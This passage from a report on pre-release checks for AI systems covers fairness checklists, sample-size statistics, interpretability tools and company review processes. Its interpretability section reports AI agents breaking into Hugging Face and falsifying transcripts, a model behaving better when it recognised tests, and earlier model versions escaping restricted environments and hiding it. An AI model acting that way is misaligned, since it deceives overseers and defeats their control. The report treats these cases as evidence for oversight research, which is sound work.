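| Sign-off | Raises the chance of detection if the approver asks for the results; puts some of the penalty on a named person |
| Hard block | Removes the option of skipping, but leaves the cost of testing unchanged |
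| Legal duty with penalties | Sets the penalty; raises the chance of detection only if someone inspects |

The hard block prevents a team from skipping the test, but the team can still save money by choosing a test that is unlikely to find anything. If a weaker test cuts the chance of finding the problem from 25 to 5 per cent, the average cost of testing falls from $120,000 to $40,000. The publishing software accepts the weaker test's file even though the problem remains.

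The company can also make honest testing cheaper by doing it earlier. Suppose that testing two months earlier would reduce the cost of delay from $400,000 to $100,000, because the team could fix the problem alongside its other work. Testing would then cost $45,000 on average and be the cheaper choice whenever the chance of detection exceeded 9 per cent. Similarly, practitioners told Ali and colleagues of better experiences when ethics staff reviewed a product early in its design.

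The calculation leaves out the harm to applicants, which is the reason for having the test. It also omits the lawsuits and lost customers the company might avoid by finding the problem first, and including these would favour testing. Finally, it treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a product manager who skips the test gets credit for the launch this quarter, while the company may pay the penalty years later, after the manager has left.

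At the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, business managers weigh the cost of compliance against the cost of a possible violation and the gains from going ahead. The fair-lending team only advises them. According to one engineer, an executive may decide that a less discriminatory model is not worth the cost, use the original, and accept the legal risk.

### What encourages testing

Lending also provides some of the best evidence that regulation can make testing routine. Black and colleagues interviewed people at institutions covered by fair-lending law. All of them described a dedicated team for monitoring compliance, and almost all believed they had to test their models for discrimination. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". An outside specialist who knew the insurance industry did not see regular bias testing there and thought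 insurers would not start unless someone required it.

Participants said that examinations by regulators influenced them more than lawsuits did. Agencies such as the CFPB can inspect a lender regularly without waiting for a complaint, which makes unfair treatment more likely to be detected even when borrowers don't realise it happened. US federal employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from individuals. Few rejected applicants know how a model scored them, so the recruiting company could have little reason to expect a penalty, even if the law allows a serious one.

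The lenders' example has limits because banks differ from software companies in many ways besides regulation, and people who work in fair lending may overstate the importance of the rules that created their jobs. Examinations also seem to encourage lenders to test what examiners look at. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for differences by race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Testing also doesn't guarantee that firms will fix the problems they find. Some modellers rejected any fairer model that performed even slightly worse, though their firms let models lose 2.5 to 5 per cent of their performance over time before retraining them.

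After the interviews, the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact, meaning unjustified differences in outcomes, from its main fair-lending rule. Lenders that tested mainly to satisfy examiners now have less reason to continue, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law still prohibits such differences. By contrast, Deng and colleagues found that companies often prepare for a new law by hiring specialists and writing policies before it takes effect. This makes it hard to measure a law's influence by comparing the months before and after its start date.

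Bad publicity is a less predictable source of pressure. Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, most commonly from disastrous media coverage. Some staff raised this risk in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. This may win support for testing for problems that journalists already cover, but it is less likely to help with obscure flaws.

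Customers can give a company a direct financial reason to test. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which work on explaining models' outputs gained support once customers showed they wanted it. Some practitioners avoid the word "fairness" and offer to help the team build a better product. One of them told Ali and colleagues that this works because everyone can support it. Both approaches depend on customers wanting the same thing as the people the model affects. The recruiting company's customers are employers, who may care more about filling a post quickly than about the older applicants they never see. However, an employer that fears a discrimination lawsuit might refuse to buy the model without test results.

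Performance targets could give staff a personal reason to test. Deng and colleagues reviewed several recent studies in which good documentation for the continuing evaluation of models counted towards some employees' targets, which kept them working on it even though it was laborious. This evidence concerns documentation, so it does not establish that targets would produce more or better tests. Practitioners who introduced fairness software to engineers told Ali and colleagues that the engineers immediately asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. If the recruiting company rewarded its engineers for reaching a particular score, they would have a reason to choose an easy test. The company could instead reward product managers for leaving enough time to run the test and fix the problems it finds.

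## Writing items that produce a test

Checklists often don't tell engineers what fairness score they have to reach. Some checklist writers leave scores out on purpose because they expect teams to focus on reaching the number. But if an item is vague, a team can complete it without measuring anything. Researchers have studied this problem only for fairness tests, using workshops, interviews and think-aloud sessions. None of these studies counted how many tests teams ran before and after someone reworded an item, so advice on wording rests mainly on what practitioners said and where they got stuck.

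### Microsoft's fairness checklist

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people about what they wanted from a checklist, then held workshops with 38, including some of the interviewees. Participants put coloured dots on items that would be easy or hard for their teams and suggested changes on sticky notes. The finished list covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it after launch.

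A few items come close to requiring a fairness test. Microsoft expects teams to define fairness criteria early, including "acceptable (levels of) deviation" from them. If a prototype misses the criteria, teams should "revise system accordingly; if this is not possible, document why", and consider abandoning development. Another item is "Undertake user testing with diverse stakeholders, analyzing results broken down by relevant stakeholder groups". Teams should do this even when the system meets its criteria, in case the criteria missed a harm.

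A team that followed these items carefully would run a test and know beforehand what counted as failure, but it would also choose the groups, measure, sample size and threshold itself. Twelve items include the advice to consider aborting development, but none specifies who would decide. The recruiting company could complete the checklist honestly even if it declared a gap of 20 percentage points acceptable and tested its model on 40 people.

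Madaio and colleagues deliberately left out thresholds. Several practitioners feared that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. One remembered people ticking off security checklists and wrongly assuming that their software was secure. Another said that if an item asked whether a team had met a certain number, "it becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". The researchers therefore used words such as "scrutinize", hoping to start discussions that teams would not otherwise have.

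Other participants had more faith in formal procedures. One said that when time is short, teams first drop tasks outside their official process. Another said that for a while teams would not delay a launch because a product was hard for people with disabilities to use, but "now they definitely block shipping". This is one employee's recollection, and accessibility problems are often easier to define than unfairness. Madaio and colleagues planned to try out their checklist with teams later, so the 2020 study can't show whether using it leads to more tests.

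### Turning an item into a task

Madaio, Chen and colleagues later asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations to adapt the Microsoft checklist to their own products (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, 2024). Three had already used the checklist at work. Most of the others described what they would do, so some of the findings are predictions.

Participants had to decide which items to keep, change or remove. One, who worked on healthcare models, described reviewing an ethics checklist at the start of a project and adding items about patients' protected information. Another asked whether teams could skip stages that weren't relevant to them. A third wanted to add fairness questions to existing reviews, such as the privacy review, because colleagues were tired of new reviews. This might get the questions answered, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could then be reduced to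 a privacy issue.

They also had to turn the items into work that somebody could do. One participant liked the item about who gains or loses power through a system, but expected the colleague who received it to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" Project-management software can make this harder. Its designers often assume that a team completes each task once, but a fairness test needs repeating whenever the model changes.

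Participants generally expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but many did not know who should judge whether an item was complete. One could not say who had the authority to decide "Go" or "No-go" after a fairness test, and wanted a trained adviser to approve the work. Another worried that a compliance officer would turn it into busywork.

Adapting the list also gave colleagues a chance to learn about fairness and to settle questions, such as why a model included race or gender, so they could refer back to the answers later. But one participant said the checklist was designed for people "engaging in good faith", and a release gate also has to work for teams that would rather not discuss fairness.

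### Where fairness tests stall

Even willing teams can struggle to specify a test. In their 2022 study of disaggregated evaluations, Madaio and colleagues interviewed and held workshops with 33 practitioners on ten teams at three companies. Seven teams attended two 90-minute workshops to design a fairness test for their own product. The researchers encouraged them to continue the work during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none had discussed it by the second, although some had done other fairness work. The teams evidently needed a meeting set aside for designing the test.

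Choosing a measure was often difficult. Some teams could use a standard one, such as the proportion of words a speech-recognition system gets wrong, but most had none. A team working on text prediction usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions, which would not necessarily reveal harm to a particular group. On a fraud-detection project, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model and the business side wanted a more lenient one. The disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the business side. The people whose payments the system might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion. If the recruiting company lets its customers choose the measure, older applicants will have no part in that decision either.

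The teams also identified more groups than they could test at once. They considered starting with those at risk of the worst harm, but many teams had no process for learning from them how serious the harm was. Other suggestions were to start with groups they already had data on, groups that mattered most to the business, or groups whose poor treatment might attract bad publicity. Three of the seven teams discussed choosing gaps that would be easy to fix, such as poor performance for speakers of British English, who are unlikely to be the people a system serves worst.

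Even after a team had chosen its groups, a lack of data could stop the test. One participant, whose team built software to identify skills in résumés, knew of no approved way to collect the data they needed. Several teams considered asking fellow employees to volunteer their demographic details, though some participants recognised that employees would not resemble the people most likely to be badly served. Employees would be an especially poor sample at the recruiting company, because all of them have already been hired. Another participant said their team had no budget for additional tests that required collecting or labelling data.

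Participants wanted their companies to supply a common list of groups. One suggested that a team that had not at least considered and prioritised the listed groups should be "missing a requirement". A common list would save each team from starting afresh and make it harder to choose only the convenient groups. The study covered the design of tests, mostly for language software, so it can't show which of these obstacles would have stopped the most tests from being run.

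### Toolkits and the ticked box

Fairness toolkits are free software packages that can measure unfairness in a model and adjust the model to reduce it. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use one for the first time. Each had used records of about 650 students in Portugal to build a model that identified who needed tutoring. They explored Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and each then chose one to test and improve their model.

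Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other information could substitute for them. At the recruiting company, a model without applicants' ages could still infer them from graduation dates.

Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. The recruiting company would make a similar mistake if it tested a yes-or-no version of a model that ranks people. Most participants copied example code directly, and only one tried to reason through the choice of fairness measures or sensitive features.

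The short session may have encouraged shortcuts, but practitioners said they faced similar pressure at work. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

Toolkits can also lead people to tests they would have missed. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied 30 practitioners, ten of whom had no practical experience with fairness methods. Those ten worked on one healthcare model, took a tutorial on a toolkit, then worked on a second one. They did not think about fairness on their own during the first task. After the tutorial, they compared fairness measures and looked for ways to reduce the gaps. The interviewers' questions may explain part of the change, since one participant credited the discussion more than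 the toolkit.

However, 12 of the 30 took the toolkit's results at face value. They were six of the ten novices, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every available measure without considering what it meant, and accepted the model if it reached thresholds that were often arbitrary. If a release form had required test results, all 12 could have attached a file that looked impressive.

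AI Fairness 360 has more than 70 measures of bias, so a team that chooses one after seeing the results can probably find one that makes its product look good. A checklist item should therefore specify the measure in advance. The team should also explain in a sentence why the measure suits the product, because that explanation is harder to copy from an example than the choice of measure.

### A rewritten item

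Suppose the recruiting company's checklist contains the item "Have you considered bias?" A replacement might be:

> Test this version of the model on at least 900 past applicants under fifty and at least 900 aged fifty or over. Report the share of each group that reaches the top fifty for a post, and a 95 per cent interval for the difference. The older group's share must be at least 0.80 times the younger group's. Attach the code and the results file, marked with the model's version number. If the model misses the threshold or the sample is too small, the vice-president for product decides whether to release it and records the reasons.

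Each part closes off an easy way to complete the item without a useful test.

| Part of the item | What a team could do without it |
|---|---|
| Groups: under fifty, and fifty or over | Compare applicants by region, because it already has their addresses |
| Measure: share reaching the top fifty | Report average scores, which can hide a gap in the shortlist |
| Sample size: at least 900 in each group | Test 40 people and report no significant difference |
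| Threshold: a ratio of at least 0.80 | Look at the gap first and then call it acceptable |
| Evidence: code, results and version number | Rely on last year's test |
| Decision: the vice-president, with reasons | Let whoever promised the launch date decide |

The longer item takes much more work and covers only age, so the company would need further comparisons for sex, race and disability. The company may also have too few older applicants on record, so the team should see the item when planning the model, while it still has time to find more data. "Have you considered bias?" could still be a useful question at an early design meeting.

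### The four-fifths rule and sample size

The 0.80 in the rewritten item comes from American employment practice. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the company's model selects 30 per cent of younger applicants and 24 per cent of older ones, the calculation is:

impact ratio = 24% ÷ 30% = 0.80

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This model's ratio is exactly 0.80, so it would just pass. The guidelines applied the rule to race, sex and ethnic groups, not age, but the ratio is calculated the same way for age. New York City's bias-audit law also uses impact ratios.

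The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote on 8 December was two to one and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the Justice Department concluded in June that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and did not intend it to affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

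The company can still choose 0.80 as its own threshold, but meeting it would not guarantee that the model is lawful. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the central question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the EEOC and opposes the government's retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. An impact ratio can reveal a difference worth investigating, but it can't show whether the tool measures what the job requires.

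A ratio also needs enough people behind it. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the gap between two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, is:

95% interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the six-point gap between 30 and 24 per cent, the results are:

| Applicants in each group | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
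|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 to +18 points | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 2 to 10 points | 0.69 to 0.93 |

With 100 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a six-point advantage for older applicants to an 18-point advantage for younger ones. The team could truthfully report that it found no significant difference, but readers would learn very little about the model from that. The model would also have failed if it had selected 23 older applicants instead of 24, because the ratio would have been 0.77.

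The company should decide how large a gap it wants to detect before it collects the data. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true six-point gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 855

A slightly more exact formula gives about 860, so the 900 in the rewritten item leaves a small margin. With 100 people in each group, the chance of detecting the gap is about 16 per cent. Smaller gaps need far more data, and detecting a difference between 30 and 27 per cent would take about 3,550 people in each group.

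Adding younger applicants can't make up for a shortage of older ones. With 900 younger applicants and 100 older ones, the interval for the six-point gap still runs from about −3 to +15 points. These calculations treat applicants as independent, although people applying for the same post compete for the same fifty places.

### Fixed thresholds and judgement

A fixed threshold is easy to enforce. The publishing software can compare a ratio with 0.80, and a manager under pressure can't quietly decide that 0.72 is close enough.

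The practitioners who worried about gaming, though, had good reason. The impact ratio depends heavily on which stage of selection the team measures. A gap of six percentage points gives a ratio of 0.40 if the model selects 10 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of the other, but 0.93 if it selects 80 and 74 per cent. The recruiting team could report an early stage that most applicants pass and not examine the final shortlist. Even an honest team might stop improving the model at 0.80 when it could easily reach 0.95.

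Chance also makes a strict cutoff less reliable. A model whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 will pass about half the time, however many people the company tests. A model that truly selects 27 per cent of both groups would miss the rewritten item's threshold about one time in six if the company tested 100 people in each group, but almost never if it tested 1,000 in each.

A person can consider the sample size and how the old model performed. But people who judge after seeing the results, with customers waiting, may accept almost anything. None of these studies compared teams with and without a threshold, so nobody knows which approach leads to more testing or less harm.

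The best approach is probably to set the threshold before the test and use judgement when a model misses it. The company should treat results from a small sample as inconclusive, not as a pass. Someone outside the launch team should approve the threshold, because a team that chooses its own acceptable gap has a reason to choose a large one.

### General lists and lists for one product

A company can write a general checklist once and use it to compare products. The checklist can also include groups or harms that a team would not have thought of. But whoever writes a general checklist can't name the right measure for every product. Someone has to choose those measures later, and the practitioners in the 2024 study often weren't sure who.

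Researchers at Spotify wrote a narrower checklist, for bias in the music service's recommendations. Items written for one product can be much more precise, but they can mislead a team that reuses them elsewhere. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then reused that version for another that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset. The same could happen if the recruiting company used its item for a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The chatbot selects nobody, so the team would have no impact ratio to report and might mark the item "not applicable". The team should instead compare how often the chatbot gives correct answers to different groups.

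Teams that build on another company's language model may not know what data it was trained on, so they can't complete checklist items about training data. They can still test how the finished product treats its users.

A short common list with a section for each product would combine some of the advantages of shared and product-specific lists. For example, the recruiting company could require every team to report results for the same basic groups, and let each team propose the measure and any extra groups. To remove a common item, a team would have to give a written reason and get approval from someone outside the team. Teams would still have to discuss what fairness means for their products, a discussion that participants in the 2024 study found useful, but they could not delete the test on their own.

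## Interpretability tests: what a gate can ask for and what is run

A checklist item on fairness can specify the groups, the measure and the threshold. An item on interpretability is harder to write because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's output and check the explanation against it. The evidence on how well people use explanations comes mainly from one observational study and a survey. Most information about what developers examine before release comes from their own publications.

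### Explaining a single score

SHAP and LIME are free tools that explain individual predictions of a finished model. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here, the players are the features of an application, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average. SHAP adds the features in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages the changes for each feature.

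Suppose the recruiting company's model uses only two features, a career gap and years of experience. The average score is 60, and one applicant gets 38. We would expect the model to give her 50 if we knew only about her gap, and 54 if we knew only about her short experience.

SHAP value of the gap = ½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (38 − 54) = −13

The same calculation for experience gives −9, and the two values add up to the full difference of −22. With dozens of features there are too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts.

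LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that, for applicants like this one, each extra month out of work lowers the score by half a point.

Both tools can mislead even a careful reader. LIME generates its altered copies at random, so a second run can give a different answer. SHAP divides credit among features that carry the same information. If the model can infer age from both graduation year and years of experience, each of those features may look unimportant even though age matters a lot. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, lists instability, possible inaccuracy and the lack of a known correct explanation to compare against as limits of these methods.

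### What data scientists made of the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Five participants used SHAP to explain the model's predictions. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a simpler kind of model that adds up a curve for each feature and so needs no separate explanation.

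Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One of the other seven said that age 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and was "not sure why", but concluded that it made sense. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

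The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts doctored to present the least important features as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. Of all respondents, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately explain the score on the chart for a single prediction, and about half did not understand it at all.

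Participants had not built the model and had nothing at stake, so a team examining its own product might look harder, but it might also be more eager to launch. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference among 23 data scientists, with novices driven by curiosity and experts more cautious.

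Nearly everyone in Kaur's survey, including those with the doctored charts, would therefore have truthfully answered yes to a checklist item that read only "Has the team produced an explanation?" Such an item could even do harm. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) cites evidence that the presence of an explanation increases some users' trust in a model even when the explanation is wrong. A vice-president who sees a chart attached to the form may approve the release more readily than one who sees none.

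As an easier remedy, the recruiting company could reasonably ask its team to try a readable model first and explain any decision not to use it. In the study, participants read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and the GAM was as accurate as the more complex model (0.907 against 0.904), though these results come from one dataset.

### Looking inside a language model

SHAP and LIME relate a model's inputs to its outputs, while other methods examine what happens in between. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in them. Researchers train it to distinguish activations from cases where the model did something, such as cheating on a task, from activations in cases where it did not. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes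 such probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work.

Researchers can also translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In a third method, steering, researchers strengthen or suppress a pattern of activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, that is better evidence that the pattern affects behaviour than a probe's correlation.

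Developers have a growing reason to do this work because they now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

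Written reasoning can also be tampered with. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched both published reports and found no mention of anyone examining the model's internal activity.

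### What banks and other developers have to do

Bank regulators have long expected banks to validate their models. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions "interpretability measures" once, as an option that, like comparison with other models, may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. It excludes generative AI and AI agents.

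It also has little force, and counts as a reminder on the scale used for release gates. A bank that ignores it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model sooner if it takes extra care. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds now excluded.

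Canada comes closer to a gate. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect in May 2027, financial institutions should set explainability requirements for their models, and reviewers independent of the developers may evaluate whether a model is explainable enough for its purpose. Someone with authority then approves the model and can accept a known weakness if the institution has other safeguards or gives a justification. Each institution decides how much explanation it needs, and neither the Canadian nor the American document requires a specific test.

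This vagueness is common. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the limited explainability of complex models as a serious problem for banks and supervisors. GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* notes that existing rules around the world address the problem only at a very high level.

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to the recruiting company, because it treats hiring software as high-risk. Article 13 does not yet apply to such systems. When it does, providers will have to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty concerns design and instructions, and a provider might try to meet it with SHAP charts, a simpler model or a clear manual. The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about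 them, but this right applies only once the system is in use.

Frontier developers can use evidence from a model's internals in release decisions without needing it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model poses very low alignment risk (the risk that it acts against its developers' intentions) and falls short of a threshold for automating AI research. A developer could reach either conclusion with or without examining the model's activations.

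### What Anthropic found inside its models

The best-documented pre-release examination is that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model behaved well in tests for misalignment, but it sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Researchers suppressed internal activity linked to this suspicion, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested, which ordinary behavioural tests could hardly have revealed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind counts this work among the examples that influenced his team's direction.

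Anthropic appears to have run this test voluntarily, since no law called for it. It released the model anyway.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much longer assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of that system card, describes internal signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no hint of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that the remaining risks were not negligible. *Overview*, from the same set of summaries, adds that earlier versions had escaped restricted environments and covered up their actions, and that the final version did so far less.

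Anthropic also introduced a gate for its own staff. It withheld agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer, from Mythos Preview during 24 hours of alignment testing that involved the company's interpretability team. This is a real checkpoint, but interpretability researchers can take part in a review without examining a model's activations. Neither case shows that a finding about a model's internals changed a release decision.

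Developers also use these methods on models that are already running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A gate that accepted a clean result from such tools in place of other safety tests would rely on them more than their developers do.

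### Whether to require an immature test

Critics of an interpretability requirement can point to Kaur's data scientists, who had working tools and a tutorial and still approved a flawed model. Methods for studying language models are even less settled. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to narrower practical problems. If a law demanded a full explanation of every model, companies could only supply documents that looked like one. CDBF warns of the opposite danger, that strict enforcement would bar banks from using the most advanced models.

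A clean result is particularly hard to interpret. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could rule out deception, since the deception might be in the part they missed. If one model in ten conceals something serious, and a probe raises an alarm for 60 per cent of those models and 10 per cent of the others, about 5 per cent of the models that raise no alarm will still be concealing something serious.

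chance of concealment after an alarm = 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%

chance of concealment after a clean result = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.81) ≈ 5%

The alarm is worth investigating, and the clean result is mildly reassuring. But if the probe caught only 20 per cent of concealing models, a clean result would lower the chance that the model is concealing something only from 10 to 9 per cent. Nobody knows what share of concealment a probe would catch in a new model.

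The argument for requiring interpretability tests is that companies won't learn to do them until they have to. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build capacity. Lenders did build permanent testing teams under fair-lending law, but they had an established way to compare approval rates. If companies wait and models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers would need methods for examining models' internals that they had never practised using. Deng and colleagues also want rules to favour substantive accountability over procedural compliance, and a duty to file an explanation would not achieve substantive accountability.

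Both sides could probably accept a rule that requires companies to examine the model and report the result honestly, and that allows them to answer "inconclusive". The rule would give companies a reason to hire people who can do the work, without rewarding companies for claiming more than the methods can show. No study has tested whether such a rule has these effects.

### What an item could demand today

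For its scoring model, the recruiting company could use this item:

> Before seeing any results, list the features that should have little effect on the score. Compute SHAP values for 500 applications. Then change each listed feature in all 500, rerun the model and report the average change in score. Give a reviewer outside the team the SHAP charts for this model and for a copy with a planted fault, without saying which is which. Record what the reviewer finds.

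Rerunning the model checks the explanation against what the model does. The team should change related features together, or it will create implausible applicants, such as one who graduated last year and has thirty years' experience. The planted fault tests the reviewer, much as Kaur and colleagues tested their participants. If the reviewer misses a deliberate penalty for career gaps, the company shouldn't treat their approval of the real model as evidence.

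A language model that can send email and edit personnel records needs a different checklist item. The developer should state which question it investigated inside the model, such as whether the model recognises tests, and how often the method succeeded and how often it raised false alarms on known cases. Someone outside the launch team should investigate any alarm before release, and the team should still run every other safety test if the result is clean. The recruiting company can't do this itself if it rents the model from a supplier that keeps the activations private, but it can ask the supplier for the results and record a refusal.

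Two further conditions need no advances in research. The developer should keep every released version in a form that investigators can run, which investigators could not do after the Hugging Face incident. The developer should also confirm that its monitors are switched on. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time.

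## Who reviews and who can stop a release inside a company

A poor test result delays a launch only if someone with the power to act on it reads it. The recruiting company could assign this review to its product manager, a specialist on another team or a committee of vice-presidents. It must also decide whether the reviewer can stop a release or only advise, whether every release needs a review, and how early the review should start. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from companies' own reports and from journalists who obtained internal documents. None of it compares testing by similar teams with and without a reviewer.

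### Inside or outside the product team

A reviewer on the product team knows the model well but usually faces the same launch date as the rest of the team. Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf had a similar conflict. A reviewer from outside the team has less to gain from the launch but needs more time to understand the product.

Meta has moved many of these decisions towards its product teams. For years, human reviewers had to approve new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they could reach billions of users, checking for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents, obtained by the American broadcaster NPR, according to which Meta would automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Under the new process,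 a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the change would simplify decision-making. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. The documents, however, showed that it was considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said at an event held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR's report contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta says the changes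 have nothing to do with replacing human reviews. In October 2025, though, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual ones.

None of these accounts includes figures on how many problems the old and new processes caught. Meta also made two changes at once. Having software list the requirements may be an improvement, since it will include the question about minors every time and a tired reviewer might not. Letting product teams confirm their own compliance is more worrying. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". The recruiting company could let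 software choose the required tests and still have someone outside the team read the results.

### Every release or only the risky ones

Microsoft also starts with a questionnaire, but uses it mainly to decide how closely to review a product. The company recently rebuilt its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software directs them to the requirements for its level of risk. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for expert guidance before release.

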